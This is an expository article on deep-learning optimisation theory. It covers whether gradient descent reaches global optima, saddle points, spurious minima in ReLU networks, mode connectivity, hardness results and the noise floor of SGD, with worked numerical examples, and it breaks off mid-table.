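# Do deep networks reach a global optimum? Noisy training, non-convex losses, early stopping and dropout

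## What would it mean to reach a global optimum?

A neural network is a function h(x; w) that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Here w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, the input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds another weight (a bias) to each result, and then applies a simple non-linear function. This is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with several such layers is deep. The image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, an example used in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016), had eight layers and about 60 million weights.

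Training is the search for good weights. It needs n examples, each an input xᵢ with its desired output yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ, which turns the gap between the network's output and the desired one into a single number. For predicting quantities the usual choice is the squared loss, (h − y)². The average loss over the examples is the training loss, or empirical risk:

Rₙ(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

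People minimize the training loss mainly to get a low true risk, R(w), which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Computing the true risk exactly would require every example the source could produce, so researchers estimate it with the test loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training. A low training loss does not guarantee a low true risk. Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training example and returns a default answer for anything else. The table has the lowest possible training loss but is useless on new examples.

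To bring the training loss down, training algorithms use its gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step over and over, but every repetition costs a pass through all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with a random handful of examples, the batch, and updates the weights by

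wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ · (average of ∇ℓ(h(xᵢ; wₖ), yᵢ) over the batch)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, k is the step number, and αₖ is the learning rate, a positive number that scales each step. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so 50,000 examples in batches of 100 make 500 steps per epoch. The batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training data. Adam, a common variant of SGD, also adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

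### Where descent can end

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The parabola x² is convex. If a convex function has a minimum, gradient descent with suitably small steps converges to it from any starting point.

When a function is not convex, the minimum that gradient descent reaches can depend on where it starts. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. This function has a local minimum near x = −0.27, where its value is −0.18 and no nearby point is lower. Its global minimum, the lowest point in the whole range, is near x = 1.09, where its value is −1.05. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the local minimum and stays there if it starts from x = 0, but reaches the global minimum if it starts from x = 0.5.

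With more than one variable, descent can also run into saddle points. The function x² − y² has zero gradient at (0, 0), but from there it rises along x and falls along y. Any point where the gradient is zero, whether a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, is called a stationary point. Scardapane's textbook explains that, for non-convex functions in general, gradient descent is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point. Finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently.

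Network losses are non-convex, as an example with two weights shows. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained on a single example with input 1 and desired output 1, has the squared loss (uv − 1)². The loss is zero at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, u = v = 0, so the function cannot be convex. The midpoint is a saddle point.

A global minimiser is any setting of the weights for which no other setting has a lower loss. The same toy example has infinitely many, since every pair with uv = 1 is one. Real networks have a lot of this redundancy. In a ReLU layer, you can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out, or swap two units along with their weights, without changing any output. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the global minimisers of networks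 with many more weights than they need typically form connected sets rather than isolated points. It is therefore a little loose to speak of "the" global optimum of a network.

### A lowest value that no weights attain

There may also be no global minimiser. For yes-or-no labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, a standard loss is the log loss, log(1 + e^(−hy)), with the natural logarithm. Suppose a model has one weight, h = w·x, and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The training loss is then log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.693 at w = 0, 0.0067 at w = 5, and 0.000045 at w = 10. Increasing w always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

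The infimum of a function is the greatest number that its values never go below. It is also the minimum if the function takes that value at some point. The function log(1 + e^(−w)) has an infimum of 0 but no minimum, even though it is convex.

Gradient descent slows down as the weight grows, because the slope, −1/(1 + e^w), shrinks almost as fast as the loss. With a learning rate of 1 and a start at w = 0, the weight needs about 150 steps to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. However long the run, the weight is finite, and a larger one would give a lower loss. Asking whether this model "reached the global optimum" therefore makes sense only in terms of the loss value.

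The example generalises to any network with the usual classification set-up: a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss, which is the many-label version of the log loss. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023) point out in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* that no such network has optimal weights for a single training example. They leave open whether this is also true with many varied examples.

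For squared losses, the existence of a minimiser is a research question of its own, and a surprisingly recent one. Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the Existence of Global Minima and Convergence Analyses*, call it perhaps the most basic question one can ask about training and found almost no results on it. They proved that minimisers exist for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), provided that the function to be learned has no jumps or unboundedly steep stretches. A jump does cause trouble. Two ReLU units can build a ramp from 0 to 1, and the steeper the ramp, the better it matches a step. With inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 1, a ramp of width δ centred on the step has a mean squared error of δ/12, so the infimum is zero, but a vertical ramp would need an infinite weight. (On a finite training set the trouble disappears,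 because the ramp only has to fit between two neighbouring examples.)

Dereich and Kassing (2023), in *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation*, extended the positive result to any number of inputs and any continuous target, still for one hidden layer. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, showed that a minimum may not exist for smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent or GELU, a relative of ReLU. If the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and data set are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps then sends the weights to infinity if the starting loss is low enough. In their experiments with ordinary optimisers, including one on handwritten digits, the weights also grew as the loss fell.

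### Four meanings of "the optimum"

Someone who asks whether a network reached the optimum may have any of four targets in mind.

Strictly, a global optimum is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible training loss, which need not be zero. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (2023) proves that for a ReLU network with too few weights for its data, no setting of the weights gives zero loss when the training inputs are generic, meaning they have no special structure such as tight clusters.

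A looser reading asks for a training loss within some small margin of the lowest. This is easier to check than it sounds because the usual losses cannot go below zero. A network with a training loss of 0.001 is therefore at most 0.001 above the lowest value, whatever that value is and whether or not any weights attain it. Dive into Deep Learning does not require the strict version, stating that "it is not really necessary to find the best solution".

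Many training runs add a regulariser, a term or technique meant to lower the true risk while accepting a higher training loss. The standard example is to minimise Rₙ(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This objective always has a global minimum, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights do and so keeps the objective from falling indefinitely as the weights go to infinity. The minimum is generally at different weights from those that minimise the training loss alone.

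And some people mean the lowest true risk, which is what a user of the network would want.

The one-weight model shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the input x = 1 has label 1 with probability 0.9 in the population, and the only training example has label 1. The regularised objective uses λ = 0.01, the margin is 0.01, and gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 1.

| Target | Where it lies | What gradient descent does |
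|---|---|---|
| Lowest training loss | Nowhere; the infimum is 0 | Approaches 0 forever |
| Training loss within 0.01 of the infimum | Every w above 4.60 | Gets there in about 100 steps |
| Lowest regularised objective | w = 3.36 | Converges to it, if run on that objective |
| Lowest true risk | w = 2.20 | Passes it at the tenth step and keeps going |

The true risk rises from 0.325 at w = 2.20 to 1.00 at w = 10, although the training loss falls from 0.105 to almost zero. A penalty of λ = 0.046 would have put the regularised minimum at w = 2.20, but choosing that value requires knowing the true risk, which the training example does not supply. Whether this model and algorithm reach the optimum therefore depends on the target. Training never reaches a minimiser of the training loss, approaches the lowest possible training loss in the limit, and reaches the minimum of the true risk but then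 moves past it. The example was constructed to separate these targets. In a real network they may be closer together, and how close is an empirical question.

### The claim under test

The claim that networks never reach a global optimum has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that reaching one isn't guaranteed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, write that for methods that use only local information, such as gradient descent, "one can not guarantee convergence to a unique global minimum". They add that this worry fed much of the early scepticism about neural networks, and that practice has since shown the scepticism to be misplaced. Bottou and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling the training problem of a deep network "intractable to solve to global optimality". Their claim is about the problem in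 general, so particular cases could still be easy.

In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) studied ReLU networks of growing size, under the condition that no setting of the weights fits the training data exactly. They proved that the probability of SGD or Adam ever reaching a global minimiser shrinks to zero as the networks grow. This happens because some ReLU units output zero on every input from the start. Their gradient is zero, so they never switch on, and the network trains as if it were smaller than it is. Do and colleagues note that training may still succeed by ending at a loss slightly above the lowest.

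That theorem concerns the training loss. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved a counterpart for the true risk, again for activations that are flat over some range, such as ReLU. They showed that, with positive probability, the trained network's true risk stays above the lowest its architecture allows. They concede that this is a weak result because the probability could be tiny, but they also show that the probability approaches one for very deep networks of limited width.

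Both results come with conditions, and the condition about exact fits is restrictive because a network with enough weights can fit its training data exactly. The popular version of the claim is that a deep network never reaches a global optimum, regardless of its size or how long it is trained.

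## Does a non-convex loss block the way to the optimum?

Descent on a non-convex loss is not guaranteed to end at a global minimum, but there may still be no other point where it gets stuck. That depends on the loss's other stationary points. In the two-weight network of the previous section, you can find all of them by hand.

### Two weights, worked through

The loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², where the ½ simplifies the derivatives. Its gradient has the components (w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂ and (w₁w₂ − 1)·w₁, which are both zero only at the origin and where w₁w₂ = 1. The points where w₁w₂ = 1 form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The loss is zero everywhere on the hyperbola and ½ at the origin.

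The second derivatives of the loss, which measure its curvature, show why the origin is a saddle point. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Here the diagonal entries are w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 2w₁w₂ − 1. At the origin the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the curvature is −1 along the line w₁ = w₂ and +1 along the line w₁ = −w₂. The loss therefore falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. On the hyperbola, the curvature is 0 along the curve and w₁² + w₂² across it.

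A local minimum is spurious, or bad, if some other setting of the weights has a lower loss. This loss has no spurious minima. Gradient descent with small steps ends on the hyperbola from almost any start. It converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂, and a random start has zero probability of lying on that line.

One practical effect of non-convexity here is that you can't average solutions. The average of the perfect solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is the saddle point (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for every input.

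### Millions of copies of one network

Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ten units computes a sum of ten terms,

h(x) = a₁σ(b₁x + c₁) + … + a₁₀σ(b₁₀x + c₁₀)

where σ is the activation function. The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum. If the ten units all differ, their 10! = 3,628,800 orderings are that many different points in weight space with the same outputs and the same loss. Two hidden layers of ten units give the square of that number, about 13 trillion. With the hyperbolic tangent as activation, you can also flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, which multiplies the count by 2 for every unit.

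This symmetry alone makes the loss non-convex in nearly every case. On a convex loss, the average of several equally good points is at least as good as they are. Averaging all 3,628,800 orderings of a network that fits its data perfectly gives every hidden unit the same weights, so the averaged network can do no more than a network with a single hidden unit. Unless one unit could fit the data perfectly, the average has a higher loss than the orderings, and the loss can't be convex.

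The copies are not a problem, because gradient descent gives the same result whichever one it reaches. A network is stuck only if it settles at a loss above the lowest possible one.

### From local minima to saddle points

For a long time, people worried that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the rather small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably, and that this reputation helped turn researchers towards methods with convex losses. Researchers later found that repeated training runs of larger networks ended at different weights but performed about equally well on test data. That would be surprising if training often got stuck in local minima of very different depths.

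Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main obstacle is saddle points. The Hessian of a function of N weights has N eigenvalues, and a stationary point where all of them are positive is a strict local minimum. If their signs were independent coin flips, all would be positive once in 1,024 cases for ten weights and about once in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Physicists had worked out a more careful version of this argument for random functions of many variables, in which stationary points with higher values curve downwards in a larger share of directions. If a network's loss behaves like these functions, stationary points with a high loss are almost always saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss close to the lowest.

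Networks are not random functions, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They found its stationary points with Newton's method, which is good at finding saddles because it divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature. On 5x² − y², for example, a Newton step from (1, 0.1) lands exactly on the saddle at (0, 0), whereas a gradient step moves y away from zero. As in the physics, the stationary points fell along a rising curve, with more downward directions at higher loss. The match was only qualitative, and the eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution exactly. Many were close to zero, which means the saddles sit on plateaus where gradient descent slows down and can look as if it has reached a minimum.

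Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive such a landscape from the network itself. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes an input times the weights along it if every unit on the path is on. They then assumed that each path has its own independent random input, although in a real network one input feeds many paths, and that each path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. They also assumed that the weights are redundant and evenly spread, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. Under these assumptions, the loss becomes the energy function of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. Mathematicians had already worked out where its minima lie. In a large network that meets these assumptions, the lowest stationary points lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and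 the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially with the size of the network.

Choromanska and colleagues call the assumptions behind their spin-glass model "possibly unrealistic". Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that together these assumptions remove the desired outputs from the loss, so the landscape would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLU and reported both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass picture. In 2026, Huang and Deng still described its assumptions as unverified for practical architectures. The spin glass is best read as an analogy, and the observation that large networks end up at similar test losses doesn't depend on it.

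### Linear networks and flat saddles

Exact proofs came first for linear networks, such as the two-weight network. These have no activation function, so they multiply the input by one weight matrix after another and can compute only what a single matrix could. Their loss is still non-convex in the weights. Under mild conditions on the data, Kawaguchi proved that with squared loss every local minimum of a linear network is global, for any depth and any layer widths, and that every other stationary point is a saddle. Huang and Deng count the restriction to squared loss as a caveat. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) removes this restriction, allowing any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, for networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

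Kawaguchi also found that some saddles have no direction of negative curvature when the network has two or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, every saddle has such a direction, as the origin does in the two-weight example. Adding a third weight to that example makes the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². Near the origin this is roughly ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so all the second derivatives are zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls if all three weights are slightly positive, but it falls only with the cube of the distance. Theorists call such a saddle degenerate.

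Degenerate saddles slow down gradient descent. The table gives the number of steps until each weight reaches 0.5 when all the weights start at the same small value and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Weights multiplied together | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 43 | 91 |
| 3 | about 985 | about 100,000 |
| 4 | about 50,000 | about 500 million |

Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle roughly doubles the time a run takes to leave it with two weights, multiplies it by a hundred with three, and by ten thousand with four. None of these runs is stuck, but someone who stopped the four-weight run after a few thousand steps would probably think it was.

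The pattern carries over to non-linear networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies deep networks with smooth activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and whose other layers start at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle at the origin does not depend on ε if r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. The total depth of the network changes only the constants, so a deep network is slow to escape only if several of its layers start small. The time is also inversely proportional to a quantity Γ, which measures how strongly the desired output correlates with the inputs taken one at a time and must be above zero for the law to hold.

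### Bad local minima in ReLU networks

Kawaguchi hoped the linear result would help explain real networks, and he extended it to ReLU networks by assuming that each path switches on at random, independently of the input and the weights. This assumption averages away the non-linearity, and the result fails without it.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single output and squared loss. They proved that the training loss has infinitely many spurious local minima (ones that are not global) if the hidden layer has at least two units, the training inputs are all different and no linear model fits the data exactly. Almost every real data set meets the last two conditions.

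Three training examples are enough to show the construction. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the desired outputs 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is the flat one at height 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9. Two ReLU units can fit them perfectly, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. Now consider the network

h(x) = 1·ReLU(0·x + 5/3) + 0·ReLU(0·x + 1) − 1

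The network outputs 2/3 everywhere, which matches the best straight line. The biases are large enough to keep both units on for all three inputs, and a ReLU that is on passes its input through unchanged. Both units stay on after any small change to the weights, so the network still computes a straight line, and no straight line has a lower loss. These weights are therefore a local minimum with a loss of 2/9, although other weights reach zero loss. Gradient descent that starts close enough ends at the same loss.

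There is still a path out of this local minimum that never raises the loss. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 0, so you can change its incoming weight to 1 and its bias to 0 without affecting the output. The unit then computes ReLU(x), and a small increase in its outgoing weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not find this path because the gradient is zero along its flat part.

Yun and colleagues stress that extra width does not remove these minima. However many hidden units there are, some region of weight space has every unit switched on for every training example, and any local minimum in that region is no better than the best linear fit. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) extends the result to any depth, to other differentiable losses and to every non-polynomial activation with a straight segment. A simple case occurs in ReLU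 networks when all the units in some layer output zero on every input. The network's output is then a constant, and training can only adjust that constant. The resulting minima fill a set with only one dimension fewer than the whole weight space.

So spurious minima exist for nearly every ReLU network and data set, but we can infer little from this about how often training ends in one. A random start would fall in the region that Yun and colleagues used only if every hidden unit were on for every example, which becomes very unlikely as the network gets wider.

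### How often training gets stuck, and what extra units change

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) measures how often this happens in a set-up where the right answer is known. A fixed "teacher" network with k ReLU units, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length one, produces the target outputs, and a "student" network of the same form is trained to match them. The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is the true risk, averaged over all possible inputs rather than a finite sample. A student with at least k units can reach zero loss by copying the teacher.

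Gradient descent often failed when the student and teacher networks had the same number of units. Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist when both have between 6 and 20 units. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero while the loss was clearly above zero, then used exact arithmetic to show that a true local minimum lies within a tiny distance of that point. In 1,000 runs for each pair of sizes, the share of runs that got stuck tended to grow with the size of the networks. Below six units, they found no spurious minima. A student with one more unit than the teacher got stuck much less often, and with two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima at sizes up to 20. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proved that adding one or two units turns several families of these minima into saddles.

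Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, then worked out where the minima lie. They replaced the weights with a small set of summary numbers, the overlaps between student units and between student and teacher units, and derived exact equations for them. The spurious minima fall into families according to how many student units point in the opposite direction to their matching teacher unit. In these minima, the correctly aligned units cancel the error from the reversed ones, so the gradient is zero and does not turn the reversed units round. Each family has its own loss value, and the final losses of 10,000 runs clustered at those values. The table shows where runs ended for a teacher with 17 units.

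| Where the run ended | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| One reversed unit | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two reversed units | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| Three reversed units | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Four reversed units | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The remaining runs ended outside these families. Adding one unit removes the simplest kind of spurious minimum. To find out why, Huang and colleagues started at a spurious minimum, added a little random noise to the weights and ran gradient descent. The network returned to the minimum when it had 17 student units but moved away when it had one more, because the noise had activated the spare unit and opened a downhill direction that the smaller network didn't have. The families with two or more reversed units still exist with one extra unit, in forms that don't arise from simply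 adding an idle unit to a smaller network.

The benefit of extra units varies with the training method. Huang and colleagues write that nearly all runs succeed with one extra unit, but in their tables the figure is 59% to 64% for ordinary gradient descent. When they compared optimisers using two extra units, ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum in 78% of runs, and a version that also trained the outgoing weights reached it in 99%. They found the same landscape for SGD with a very small learning rate.

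These experiments use small networks and artificial data, and "extra" here means larger than the teacher. In practice, the network's size relative to its training set is usually what matters, and a later section covers proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in very wide networks. Still, the experiments show that a network can have bad minima that extra width makes rare but does not eliminate.

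### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two separately trained networks can be connected by a path along which the loss stays roughly constant, so they need not lie in separate pits. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) both report such paths. The paths are bent, because the loss is high along the straight line between the two networks.

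The two-weight network shows why spare units help. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where one of the weights is zero, and the loss there is ½. Adding a second hidden unit makes the output u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Suppose the first unit starts at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). The first unit's weights can shrink to zero while the second's grow, keeping the output at 1. The second unit's weights can then shrink back to zero while the first's grow again, this time both negative. The first unit ends at (−1, −1) and the second at (0, 0), and the loss is zero along the whole path. The straight line between these two solutions still passes through the origin, where the loss is ½.

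*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. In a wide network trained by SGD, you can remove many of the units and scale up the rest with little change in the loss. The removed units can then be used to build a path between two solutions. For networks with one hidden layer, a path of seven straight segments joins any two SGD solutions, even if they come from different data samples, starting weights and training lengths. The rise in loss along the path shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. The theorem assumes squared loss and training that uses each example only once, and its bound on the rise in loss grows very quickly with training time. Huang and Deng also cite a proof that for sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, the set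 of weights with training loss below any given value is connected.

Later, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found that multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not just single paths, join many independently trained networks. Starting from one trained network, they found such a region in a few more epochs. An ensemble of networks drawn from it predicted more accurately than an ensemble of independently trained networks.

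So the end points of training are less isolated than the picture of separate pits suggests. They aren't necessarily global minima, because a path of constant loss can connect two networks that are equally far above the lowest loss. Networks along the path can also make different predictions on new inputs, which is why combining them can help. The later discussion of path dependence covers whether a straight line is enough to connect two runs that share their first steps.

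### Worst-case hardness

The evidence so far comes from typical networks and particular constructions, whereas complexity theory studies whether one method can succeed on every possible data set. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network can fit a given set of examples, even if the network has only two hidden units and one output unit, each with two possible output values.

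Later proofs covered ReLU networks and placed the problem in a class that is probably harder still. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues showed in 2022 that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit its data exactly is ∃R-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This holds even with only two inputs and two outputs. For some data sets of rational numbers, every exact solution includes irrational weights, so a computer that stores weights as fractions cannot represent the optimum.

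Finding the global optimum is hard in general, but tiny cases can be solved exactly. Suppose a ReLU network has one input, k hidden units and n training examples. Each unit is on for either the leftmost few or the rightmost few examples, which gives 2n possibilities. You can rescale each unit so that its outgoing weight is +1 or −1. Once you fix those choices for all the units, the output is linear in the remaining weights, so the squared loss is convex and a standard solver finds its exact minimum. The lowest loss over all the choices is guaranteed to be the global minimum, whereas gradient descent can't guarantee reaching it.

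This means solving (4n)ᵏ convex problems. With 100 examples, that is 400 problems for one unit and 160,000 for two, which an ordinary computer can handle. For ten units it is about 10²⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ if we skip reorderings of the same units. With d inputs instead of one, the number of possibilities for each unit grows roughly as nᵈ, so the method is infeasible for photographs even with a single unit.

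This kind of hardness applies to networks that are too small for their data or only just large enough. When a network has n hidden units for n examples, fitting is usually easy, because one can choose the incoming weights at random and then solve n linear equations in n unknowns for the outgoing weights.

### Parity

Even large networks face a second kind of hardness, which concerns learning rather than fitting. Parity functions are an example. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd. There is one parity function for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and a ReLU network of modest size can compute any of them.

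Kearns proved that no efficient method can learn parities from statistical queries. A statistical query requests the average of some bounded quantity over all inputs and gets an answer that may be off by a small tolerance τ. Gradient descent over the whole data distribution uses such queries, because each component of the gradient is an average of this kind. Parities are hard to learn this way because any two parity functions are uncorrelated over random bit strings. So for any query, all but at most 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits give answers within τ of the same value. A query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.001 that is a million, so 50 bits take about a billion queries and 100 bits about 10²⁴.

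Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, conclude that gradient descent cannot learn ReLU networks whose width grows in proportion to n in a polynomial number of steps. This applies to the family of functions as a whole, so some members may be easy to learn. The result covers gradient descent on the full average loss, and they cite work that extends it to SGD with moderately large batches and limited precision. Other algorithms do much better. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination recovers the hidden subset from slightly more than n examples.

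### Hard to learn without bad minima

Furman and colleagues tested whether gradient descent fails on parity because it gets caught in a bad local minimum. They used a tree tensor network, a generalisation of linear networks that they could analyse completely. Its weights sit at the nodes of a tree, and each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it by a function that is linear in each output separately, such as a product. If you code 0 as (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), a node can compute AND, OR or exclusive-or, so the tree can represent any logical formula that uses each variable once. Parity is one such formula, so the tree can represent targets that gradient descent can't learn efficiently.

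Weights have minimum norm if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) has minimum norm and (2, ½) does not, although both output 1. Furman and colleagues proved, as their main theorem, that for any target the tree can represent, every local minimum of the squared loss that has minimum norm is global, with a loss of zero. They checked this theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Training with infinitely small steps stays at minimum norm if it starts there, and a penalty on the squared weights drives it there. From any other weights that don't already fit the target, a path that never goes uphill leads to a lower loss.

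Training can still get stuck at a degenerate saddle, where some direction lowers the loss, but only very slightly at first. For the parity of n bits, one such point is where every weight is ½ and the network outputs ½ for both possible answers, whatever the input. Moving a small distance r away from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻³³, which no practical optimiser could detect.

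Rawal and DeWeese's work is consistent with this. In their law, the escape time is inversely proportional to Γ, the correlation between the output and individual inputs. For a parity of two or more random bits (coded as −1 and +1), that correlation is exactly zero, so their law does not apply and there is no first-order signal to start the escape.

Furman and colleagues suggest that the saddle may cause the hardness, but they didn't prove that training runs into it. They also show that dropping the conditions of their theorem on minima can bring spurious minima back, as happens in ReLU networks. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a landscape without bad minima must be easy to descend.

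### Ordinary data

Hardness proofs concern the worst case. They rule out any theorem that gradient descent learns every function a network can compute, and any efficient algorithm that finds the exact optimum of every small network. An explanation of why training works must therefore rely on properties of the data or the size of the network.

These hardness proofs don't show that photographs or text are hard to learn. Their data sets are built to encode other difficult problems, and with parity, you can't tell anything about the label until you look at all the relevant bits together. In ordinary data, partial information usually helps. A few pixels already make one digit more likely than another, so a crude network early in training lowers the loss, and the next step can build on it. It is not settled how much of this structure a task needs, and Furman and colleagues built their model to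 study that question.

Blum and Rivest's hardness result is about the training loss and doesn't apply to networks with many more units, while the parity result is about the true risk. A network with enough weights can reach a global minimum of the training loss by interpolating a few thousand parity examples and still do no better than chance on new ones.

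## Why does stochastic gradient descent not settle at a point?

SGD can fail to settle for two separate reasons, even on a convex loss with one weight, which has no saddle points or bad minima. Random batches make the gradient noisy, so the weights keep moving after they reach a minimum. Steps that are too long for the curvature of the loss also overshoot the minimum, even when the gradient is exact.

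### The noise floor

Take the loss L(w) = ½λw², where λ > 0 is the curvature and the global minimum is at w = 0. The exact gradient is λw. SGD uses λw + ξ instead, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance s², independent from step to step. With a constant learning rate η, the update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(λwₖ + ξₖ) = (1 − ηλ)·wₖ − η·ξₖ

The first term shrinks the weight towards zero and the second kicks it in a random direction. Let Vₖ be the average of wₖ² over many runs. The kick is independent of the weight, so the two contributions add:

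Vₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²·Vₖ + η²s²

V stops changing when the two sides balance, which happens at

V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

The average loss then exceeds the minimum by ½λV = ηs²/(2(2 − ηλ)). With λ = 1, s² = 1 and η = 0.1, V is 0.053 and the excess loss is 0.026. Training for longer does not reduce this excess, which is why people call it a noise floor.

Two training examples can be enough to keep stochastic gradient descent from settling at a point. Let the targets y be 1 and −1, and let the loss on each example be ½(w − y)². The average loss is ½w² + ½, which is lowest at w = 0. Its gradient is w, but a batch of one gives either w − 1 or w + 1, so the error is ±1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at the global minimum moves to 0.1 or −0.1 on the first step.

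Averaging over a batch of B independently drawn examples divides the noise variance by B. The table shows how this changes the floor and how long the average weight takes to cover 99% of the distance to the minimum.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Excess loss | Steps needed | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.026 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.013 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0025 | 459 | 459 |
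| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0026 | 44 | 440 |

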